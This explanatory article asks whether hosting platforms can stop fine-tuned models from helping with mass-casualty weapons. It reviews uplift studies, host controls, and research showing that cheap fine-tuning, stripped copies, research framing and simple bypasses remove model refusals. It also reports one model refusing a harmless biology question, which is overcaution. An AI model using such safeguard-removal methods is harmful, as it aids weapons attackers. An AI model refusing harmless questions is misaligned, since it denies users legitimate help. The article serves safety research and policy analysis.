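# Can hosting platforms stop fine-tuned models from helping with mass-casualty weapons, and what do terms of service achieve?

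## What are fine-tuned models, hosting platforms and weapons uplift?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Businesses and researchers often want a model that behaves slightly differently from the version its developer released, so they train it further on their own material. Hosting platforms train, run or distribute models for others, whether or not they built the models themselves. Their contracts and licences usually contain a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that typically includes help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

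Some developers now treat that entry as more than boilerplate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But safeguards built into a model may not remain after a customer fine-tunes it.

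### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A model's learning is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the answers. For the most part, nobody can identify the number that holds a given fact or rule. Knowledge and habits are spread through the same weights, so training aimed at one habit can disturb another.

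Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A software firm might use a few hundred resolved support tickets, pairing each customer's question with the reply that a good member of staff sent. Training adjusts the model's weights so that its own replies become more like those. Afterwards the model writes in the firm's tone, gets the product names right and sends invoice complaints to the billing team, without anyone having written rules for this. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. OpenAI says thousands of organisations have trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service, including the job site Indeed, which sends job seekers personalised recommendations.

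Refusal training uses the same methods for a different purpose. The developer trains the model to imitate examples of declining dangerous requests. Human raters may then compare pairs of answers, and further training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. In some versions, another AI system does the rating, guided by written principles. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, cautions that all of these methods change surface behaviour but leave the underlying capability in place. A model that declines a question about a pathogen may still be able to answer it. Because the tendency to decline is stored in the weights, later fine-tuning can weaken or remove it, sometimes by accident.

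A stripped model is one that has been altered so that it no longer refuses most harmful requests. Tamper resistance is researchers' term for how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard built into the weights.

### What counts as uplift

It is tempting to measure the danger of a stripped model by the questions it will answer. The better measure is uplift: the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with what that person could do using other available sources. In symbols,

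*uplift = P(success with the model and other sources) − P(success with other sources alone)*

Weapons uplift is how much a model raises someone's chance of success above what it would be without the model. If someone has a one in a thousand chance using a library and a search engine, and the same chance with a stripped model added, the uplift is zero, even if the conversation looks alarming. The model may have repeated what a textbook already offers, or made an error that a novice cannot spot. Or the answer may have been correct and new to the reader, who still lacks the materials, money or practical skill to use it. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that in biology, a lack of skill, rather than of knowledge, is often what stops an untrained person. Their pilot study at Los Alamos therefore compared people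 who had an AI model with people who had only the internet.

Measurements also show a gap between good answers and uplift. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 people with little or no relevant training to draw up attack plans on paper, some with a pre-release model and some with ordinary internet search. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model's instruction reached expert level often enough to cross the study's threshold in all four domains, but access to the model made plans materially better than search did only in the radiological domain. A retest after the developers added safeguards no longer found that effect. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically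 significant, cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both when people started from nothing and when they revised an existing plan. A finding of no material uplift therefore does not rule out smaller effects, and nobody tried to carry out any of the plans.

A model can also give uplift by answering only questions that look harmless. Help with planning, or with troubleshooting a procedure that keeps failing, might matter more than a fact the user could have looked up. This makes it harder for platforms to recognise dangerous requests from their wording.

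"Uplift" has no settled meaning, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several uses of it. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute reserves the term for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do real harm. The developer Anthropic uses it in a similar way, for these four kinds of weapon, but gives no method for measuring it. OpenAI has applied it to the difference between one version of a model and the next, which involves no human. "Mass-casualty" also has no settled meaning. Here it describes a weapon that can kill or injure many people; Gupta and colleagues used a figure of 100 casualties for most of their scenarios.

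Comparing a model with "other available sources" also requires choosing which sources to count. Gupta and colleagues compared their model with public tools such as search. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, recommends comparing a new release with existing AI models as well, on the grounds that a model which merely repeats what is already cheap and accessible adds little risk. If anyone can download an equally capable stripped model elsewhere, a hosting platform prevents very little by blocking one customer. Every other platform could make the same argument, but it would be a poor reason for all of them to stop checking.

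### Three kinds of host

How much a platform can do depends mainly on who holds the weights.

Some developers fine-tune their own closed models for customers, and the weights never leave the developer's servers. At OpenAI, the customer uploads a file of examples, the company trains the model, and the customer gets back an identifier for calling the tuned model over the internet. This kind of service is shrinking. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, inactive ones lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Microsoft has meanwhile extended fine-tuning of two older OpenAI models for its existing customers. Microsoft did not develop those models, but it is in much the same position as a developer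 because customers never receive the weights.

Other services train and run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. According to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, these made up over half of the commercially available foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which others build) in 2025. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

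Tinker, from the company Thinking Machines Lab, is one such service. Customers write a short program that controls the training, and the company's machines do the heavy computing, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Cookbook*, a companion collection of code, includes the few lines needed to download the trained weights. Once customers have the weights, they can leave the service, and the company can no longer supervise the model.

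Model repositories distribute files for use elsewhere. Hugging Face is the best known. Its page for Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, offers commands for running the model on the user's own computer, and questions to a model run this way don't pass through Hugging Face. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) still applies to downloaded copies, because it covers the weights and any modified version. A Hugging Face discussion titled *Apache-2.0 license clarification* also describes the policy as applying to the weights and not only to access through the company's servers.

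One company can play several of these roles. Thinking Machines Lab develops a model, releases its weights and runs a training service. According to the comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025), Alibaba keeps its frontier model closed but publishes the weights of a less advanced family, with no tamper-resistant safeguards. The table therefore describes roles more than companies. It lists what a host can see and do, which may be much more than the host actually does.

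| | Developer tuning its own closed model | Cloud service for open-weight models | Model repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Receives it and can reject it | Receives it and can reject it | Normally never sees it |
| Finished weights | Holds them; can test or withdraw them | Holds a copy; can test or delete that copy | Holds the uploaded files; can test or remove them |
| Live requests | Can read and block all of them | Can read and block those that run on its servers | Sees none |
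| Customer identity | Knows the account holder and can ask for proof | Knows the account holder and can ask for proof | Knows the uploader's account; knows downloaders only if it requires sign-in or approval |
| Copies elsewhere | None, barring theft | No control once a customer downloads the weights | No control |

The identity row slightly overstates how much hosts know about their users. An account holder is often a firm, and the person typing may be one of that firm's thousands of users, whom the platform does not know. The middle column covers two situations. The cloud company has nearly as much control as a closed developer while the customer keeps the model on its service, but almost none over a copy the customer downloads. If the base model has open weights, a customer whom the service turns away can try again on another service or on private hardware, because the base model is already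 available elsewhere.

### Where a host can step in

A host can act before training, before release, during use and after a violation.

Before training, a hosting platform can screen customers and inspect the examples they supply. Microsoft inspects the examples automatically when it imports the data. If its system finds harmful content above a set severity, the training job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories of harmful content.

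A host can run a pre-hosting evaluation, which tests the customised model before anyone may use it. Microsoft runs one on each newly trained model before the customer can deploy it, and OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* guide describes an assessment of the finished model across 13 safety categories. For a repository, the equivalent point is when the model is uploaded. One weakness of these tests is that they cover only the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with other software) combined with specialised biological tools may have abilities that do not show when evaluators test either one alone.

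During use, a host that runs the model can screen requests or answers with an output classifier, a separate program that blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier also blocks some legitimate science, so customers care as much about its false positive rate (the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags) as about how many dangerous cases it catches. The host can also monitor an account over weeks for patterns that no single request reveals.

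After a violation, a hosting platform can close the account, switch off the tuned model or take down the files. On a closed service, switching off the model ends all access to it. A repository that removes a file stops new downloads from its own site, but copies already downloaded remain in use or available to share. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall them after that.

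A closed developer can act at all four of these moments, and so can a cloud service as long as the model stays on its platform. A repository can act only at upload and takedown, and through any conditions it sets on downloading.

The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of safeguards against biological misuse instead groups them by five functions. Capability limitation tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, usually by filtering the training data, or to remove it afterwards. Behavioural alignment, which includes refusal training, leaves the knowledge in place and shapes the model's responses. Detection and intervention includes classifiers and account monitoring. Access control governs who may use the model and how much of it they may use, through staged launches, blocks on sanctioned countries or identity checks. The fifth function is support for defences outside the AI industry,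 for instance by sharing information about threats with DNA synthesis companies so that they can better screen orders.

The same brief also sorts safeguards by where they operate, which may be the more useful division for questions about hosting. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights, so they are copied with the file, and anyone who trains the model further can damage them. System-level safeguards, such as classifiers, run on the server around the model. A customer's fine-tuning does not affect them, but a customer who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Societal-level safeguards work in the physical world and do not depend on which model somebody used or who hosted it.

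The Forum does not rank any of these by effectiveness. It lists refusal training and automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs as the two technical safeguards that all its member firms had written into their safety frameworks by July 2025. It still listed identity verification as experimental or proposed. Fine-tuning can undo refusal training, and automated monitoring works only while the model runs on a server that somebody is watching.

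## How much could a customised model help someone make a mass-casualty weapon?

Fine-tuning can make a model more useful to an attacker in two ways. It can remove refusals, so the model gives answers it was already capable of giving. It can also give the model new abilities by training it in the relevant science.

Suppose a person's chance of making a weapon is *N* with no model, *R* with the released model, *S* with a stripped copy, and *T* with a stripped copy that someone has also trained in the relevant science. The uplift from that last model is

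*T − N = (R − N) + (S − R) + (T − S)*

*R − N* is the help anyone can get from the ordinary model, and checks on customised models don't reduce it. *S − R* is the extra help from a model that no longer refuses, and *T − S* is the extra help from added skill.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it new knowledge or skills, so the base model's capability limits how much the change can help someone. If the base model would misdiagnose a failed experiment, the altered copy will too. The same change could achieve almost nothing on a weak model but matter a great deal on a strong one. It also helps little when the released model rarely refuses, or when users can get past its refusals by rewording a request. Training that adds skills isn't limited in this way, but it takes expertise, suitable training material and a lot of computing.

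### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to measure both effects before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a new model refused unsafe requests, but that is of limited use when anyone can alter the model afterwards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead altered the larger gpt-oss model themselves, kept the altered versions inside the company, and tested how capable they had become in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars who lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

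OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the work. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices enough help, beyond what they could find elsewhere, to create a known biological threat. The second is whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

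To judge whether the altered gpt-oss had reached High capability, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below High. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the ordinary one. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3. It did worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

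Among open-weight models, OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four in biology, but often not by much. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on laboratory know-how, was slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on questions about protocols, and was within the margin of error of all three on long written answers. It was clearly ahead on a test of troubleshooting. On most tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss without web access. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already available but would not substantially advance it, and this contributed to the decision to release the model.

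Losing refusals can have a large effect on test scores. On one test, which requires long written answers on sensitive biological subjects, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the alterations, it scored above the human expert baseline. Most of the other tests use harmless questions that the released model already answered, so gains there had to come from added skill or better use of tools. Wallace and colleagues also made a version with only the refusals removed, which refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities.

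The team did not give the rival open-weight models the same treatment, and acknowledges that this understates those models' worst-case capabilities. The omission probably makes gpt-oss look further ahead of its rivals than it was, so it doesn't weaken the case for release, but how capable the rivals would have become is unknown. As a general rule, requiring each new model only to be close to those already available can also let capability rise a long way without any single release looking significant.

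Both closed and open-weight models have improved since the study. When it appeared, OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. By November 2026 the company was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, several generations after o3. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher put one harmless question about a diagnostic method to several models, and an expert molecular biologist graded their reports. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, successors to two of the models in OpenAI's comparison, each scored 85%, and DeepSeek's report cost five cents. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer.

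One question scored by one grader isn't enough to rank models, and Kimi K3's score fell to 75% at a lower effort setting. Still, OpenAI's 2025 result covers only one base model, and the strongest base models now available to download are considerably better, so the result shouldn't be generalised to all stripped models.

### Written and computer tasks

Tests of a model's answers don't measure how much it helps the person using it. Trials that compare people with and without models come closer to measuring this uplift, and the early ones found little. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that an OpenAI study of 100 participants found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4 over the internet alone. A RAND exercise found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans.

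Models from 2025 made a much bigger difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 biology novices across eight sets of difficult problems. Ten had no science background and answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had science and programming backgrounds, and most did one long coding task, either with models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

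Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also outscored experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores, though the comparison was not quite like for like because the experts had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes per question. The groups were also small, and participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

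In this trial, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a more practised user might have gained more. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. If their reports are accurate, a copy with the safeguards removed would have added little for these users, because refusals were hardly holding them back. Such a copy would add more if the released model refused more reliably.

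These results seem at odds with the trial by Gupta and colleagues, which found a material benefit only in the radiological domain. But the two studies set different tasks. Gupta's participants drew up whole attack plans, while Zhang's answered questions with known solutions, and a person can get many more questions right without producing a much better plan. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading AI safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on difficult biology problems, which supports claims about access to expertise but supports claims about weapons only indirectly.

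### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They had safety training and a short course on using language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work.

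Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

Such low completion rates make the test weak, though. The researchers had planned the trial expecting rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

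There were signs that models helped people make partial progress. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also grew cells about six days sooner and succeeded at it more often, though the difference in success rates (69% against 55%) narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a slight hindrance and with more than a doubling. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to treat it as exploratory.

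The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project, which made the work easier than it would be in reality. But the models are now old, and most participants were not skilled at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

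One common explanation for why the models helped so little is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing a task and find hard to write down. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models' frequent errors were another reason.

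Working for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez and colleagues went back through the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on one task that begins with planning at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as getting that planning step right. The notebooks showed that only 29 had gone into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56. So lack of manual skill may explain less of the failure than it first appeared to. (The 29 may also have been more careful workers than the rest, in which case 41% flatters the group as a whole.)

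Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. That seems reasonable, since a model that gives wrong advice at an essential step can't offer much uplift, whether or not it refuses. It is much harder to guess how many more novices would reach the end with correct advice without running another trial.

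Researchers also disagree about how strong a barrier manual skill is. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people use "tacit knowledge" to refer to abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The Cambridge trial gives some support to this view, because more than half of the people without models learned to grow cells within eight weeks. However, about 95% of participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though they had a well-equipped laboratory and nobody was trying to stop them, which gives some support to the paper's critics.

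Automation could also weaken the barrier. Chan and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which a robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. But they judge that uplift so far has mainly affected digital work, and that physical execution is still a substantial obstacle. They also caution against directly comparing figures from such different studies. The fourfold gain in accuracy on Zhang's problems and the 1.4-fold gain on Hong's laboratory tasks therefore measure different things.

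Developers have begun to test models on tasks closer to practical laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation that uses harmless organisms to measure how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. Another evaluation tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. A model that did well on both could give a user some of the expert judgement that Jia and colleagues consider hardest to acquire. A simulation can't show whether that user would carry out the work competently.

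### Would terrorists use it?

The trials measure only one of the quantities that determine how much harm to expect:

*expected casualties = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × casualties if it does*

People who worry about AI and mass-casualty weapons tend to emphasise that one successful attack could kill thousands, so even a small rise in its probability is important. Sceptics mostly doubt that many people would attempt one.

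The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) sets out a case for concern. Stephen Casper and three co-authors imagine that an AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack has already happened, then work backwards to mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that might have contributed to it. They finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

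Casper explained the group's reasoning to Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. The group counts a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds it took from frontier AI laws. It predicts that a very large AI-enabled attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

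That prediction mainly rules out a closed frontier model with good safeguards, so it excludes less than it might seem to. A cyberattack could also meet the damage threshold without killing anyone. The pre-mortem helps identify which decisions to examine, including those made by companies that distribute models, but it doesn't measure the probability that anybody will make a biological or chemical weapon.

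*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a December 2025 RAND study in which Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey found that current models could successfully guide users through technical processes needed to develop biological weapons. This is evidence about the quality of the guidance, but the Cambridge trial is a reminder that novices may not ask for the right guidance or may fail to follow it.

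There is firmer evidence that terrorists are using AI at all. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who told her that it had begun using AI years earlier. Juelich, who also co-wrote the pre-mortem, reports that investigators at the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, a finding the office published on 18 November 2026. Her examples are bombings and strikes on the electrical grid, which do not require a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon.

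Sceptics point out that terrorists have mostly chosen weapons that are cheap, easy to obtain and reliable, such as guns, knives, vehicles and simple explosives. They adopt new weapons technology much more slowly than new communication technology. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious operational capability. Politicians have also warned for many years about devastating cyberattacks by terrorists, but investigators have not confidently traced any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist group. Sceptics conclude that the evidence does not support these scenarios, and that preparing for them takes security agencies' time away from more ordinary threats. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* takes a fairly similar view, predicting that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than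 revolutionary".

In *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion piece in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that AI is more likely to increase the death toll of conventional attacks than to enable attacks with mass-casualty weapons. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, while the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 and the Islamic State group's attacks in Paris killed 130. No terrorist has carried out a nuclear or radiological attack. Brobst attributes much of the difference in lethality between conventional attacks to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which a chatbot can help with. He thinks developers are right to guard against mass-casualty weapons but objects that they give conventional attacks much less attention.

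How reassuring the historical record is depends on why such attacks have been rare. If terrorists prefer guns and bombs, better technical advice will not change much. But al-Qaeda wanted mass-casualty weapons and failed to develop them, which shows that a lack of ability can also stop a group, and a capable model might reduce that obstacle. Almost all of the record predates such models, so it can't settle how a group like al-Qaeda would fare with one. It does suggest that serious attempts will be few, which helps explain both why sceptics are calm and why each attempt matters.

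Attackers also differ in what they could gain. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to get information and troubleshooting help but still lack expertise and equipment. Organised groups can pool their skills and act on the same help more easily. States may gain proportionately less because they start with so much, although a modest improvement could still matter in a well-equipped weapons programme.

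Terrorist groups tend to prefer cheap and reliable tools, so they are less likely to train new skills into a model than to use one whose refusals have been removed. The attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study needed specialists and millions of dollars of computing, and few terrorist groups would spend their money that way. A copy whose refusals someone else has removed can be free to download, and Wallace and colleagues note that the public can already get such versions of many open-weight models. These copies can't give better advice than the base model could.

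## What does fine-tuning remove from a model's safeguards?

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals quickly and cheaply, even when nobody intends it. A company that fine-tunes a model only to improve its support assistant can end up with one that answers questions the original developer trained it to decline.

### Why refusals come off easily

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Refusal training comes later and uses far less material. Suppose a bank trains an assistant to decline questions about tax. The pretraining data included thousands of documents on tax law, and a few hundred examples of refusal don't erase what the model learned from them. The examples only make a refusal the most likely reply to a tax question. If the bank later trains the same model on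 transcripts of staff answering customers fully, the model can start answering tax questions again, even if none of the transcripts mentions tax.

Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of a model's capabilities and rarely alters the capabilities themselves, a conclusion quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Refusals are a wrapper of this kind, and more fine-tuning can remove them. *Deep Ignorance* reports that attackers can consistently undo existing protections within several hundred training steps or fewer, where each step is one small adjustment to the model's weights.

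Unlearning, which is meant to make a finished model forget dangerous material, has much the same weakness. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that very little further training can restore the lost capability. Such a quick recovery suggests that the knowledge never left the weights, since the model would otherwise have to learn it again from the beginning.

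Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises 2023 work by researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM on two leading chat models, one closed and one open-weight. After fine-tuning on a tiny amount of harmful data, both models answered most harmful requests. On the closed model, this cost less than $0.20 through the developer's own fine-tuning service. The models also began answering kinds of harmful request that were absent from the training data, which suggests that the training had removed a general restraint rather than taught them particular misdeeds. Fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, but by less.

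Those two models are long out of date, but newer models have the same weakness. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* described tests of 21 of the most popular open-weight models, carried out with the non-profit FAR.AI. The researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21.

The Stanford brief concluded that a closed model that customers can fine-tune is much closer in risk to an open-weight model than regulators assumed. That seems right for refusals alone, but a closed host can still monitor how customers use the tuned model. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* argues that safeguards that merely suppress knowledge can plausibly work only when users must go through an interface that the developer monitors.

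### Harmless training and unstable scores

Accidental damage to safeguards is hard to measure because safety scores vary even when nothing important has changed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how much they vary.

The team, at the National Research Council Canada, fine-tuned two small open-weight models on two widely used collections of harmless questions and answers. They trained each combination of model and collection five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. They saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each of five passes through the data. A second set of runs brought the total to 150 checkpoints. The team then gave the models 440 unsafe requests, ten from each of 44 categories, and used another language model to judge whether each reply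 gave substantial help. A score of 0.5 means a model fulfilled half of the requests.

Every fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests than the model it started from, but the size of the increase varied a good deal. In the most extreme case, the same model trained on the same data for the same time scored 0.73 with one random seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 answers out of 440.

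Scores also varied when the researchers tested a single checkpoint five times. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The variation in scores was generally larger for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choice is, made one of the two models more harmful on average and had no clear effect on the other.

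In the second set of runs, Fraser and colleagues kept the harmless questions but replaced the human answers with answers the model itself had written. Training on these did far less harm to safety, and after one pass through one of the collections the model was slightly safer. So retraining is not very damaging in itself, and most of the damage seems to come from material that is new to the model. Customers usually pay for fine-tuning because they have something new to teach the model.

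Both models were small, so the results may not carry over exactly to the largest ones. But the study gives two good reasons to distrust a single test result.

The variation between seeds matters when someone reuses an old result. The Canadian results suggest that if a customer retrains its model every month with the same settings and nearly the same data, January's safety score may not apply in June. A platform that tests the exact copy it is about to serve only has to account for variation between repeated tests.

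Variation between tests is more serious for rare failures. Suppose a model answers 5% of dangerous requests in some category, and the benchmark contains ten of them. If the answers are independent, the chance that the model refuses all ten is

*0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60*

The model would get a perfect score in that category six times out of ten, but a user who made 20 such requests would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A benchmark this small can distinguish a model that has lost most of its refusals from one that has kept them. Showing that a model almost never helps with weapons would take many more questions and repeated runs.

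The judge adds some error. In earlier tests it agreed closely with human raters (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but it assesses only whether the model fulfilled the request, not how harmful the reply is. For one hate-speech request, Fraser and colleagues found that one model's reply counted as fulfilling the request but was essentially harmless, while another model's reply was highly toxic.

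### Compliance and useful help

The same difference matters even more for weapons, where a model can comply with a request and give the wrong answer. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, launched a benchmark on 1 July 2026 that measures both whether models comply and whether their answers help. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) describes testing 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses, each a single question with no follow-up. The two models stripped of their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

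*Guardrails Under Test*, a longer article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports a total of nearly 2,500 graded responses, which would mean about 90 per model. That is enough to show that the two stripped models refused very little, but it would include few questions about any single type of weapon.

Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. Another 15% opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, so a test that only looked for an apology at the start would have counted them as safe. Around a third of all responses gave what Tech Against Terrorism calls usable uplift, meaning more than a web search would easily turn up. If full refusals gave none, roughly a quarter of the remaining responses also gave no usable help. In symbols,

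*P(useful answer) = P(model answers) × P(answer is accurate and adds something, given that it answers)*

Stripping a model's safeguards pushes the chance that it complies with a harmful request towards 1, but doesn't make its help more useful and may make it less so. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that stripped models can perform measurably worse than the originals, and notes that "confident nonsense carries no uplift". OpenAI's version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed kept its general abilities, so the loss isn't inevitable. Tech Against Terrorism itself warns that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating", because what matters is how serious the help is.

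The benchmark's results on accuracy are worrying, but less specific than its results on compliance. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information. Nine produced material that the article describes as technically accurate and actionable. The article's example concerns explosives, so the finding doesn't show that any model gave accurate help with a biological weapon. The graders also compared answers with search results and did not watch people try to use them, so the benchmark didn't measure how much the answers would help someone build a weapon.

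Ordinary models already refused inconsistently, so in some categories fine-tuning had little to remove. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. When users said a request was for research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%, though the technical content was the same.

Anthropic's tests also found weak safeguards in GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI, which helped write the open-weight risk framework with Concordia AI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated cyberattacks. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so the comparison isn't neutral, but a bypass rate of 64% is high even without it.

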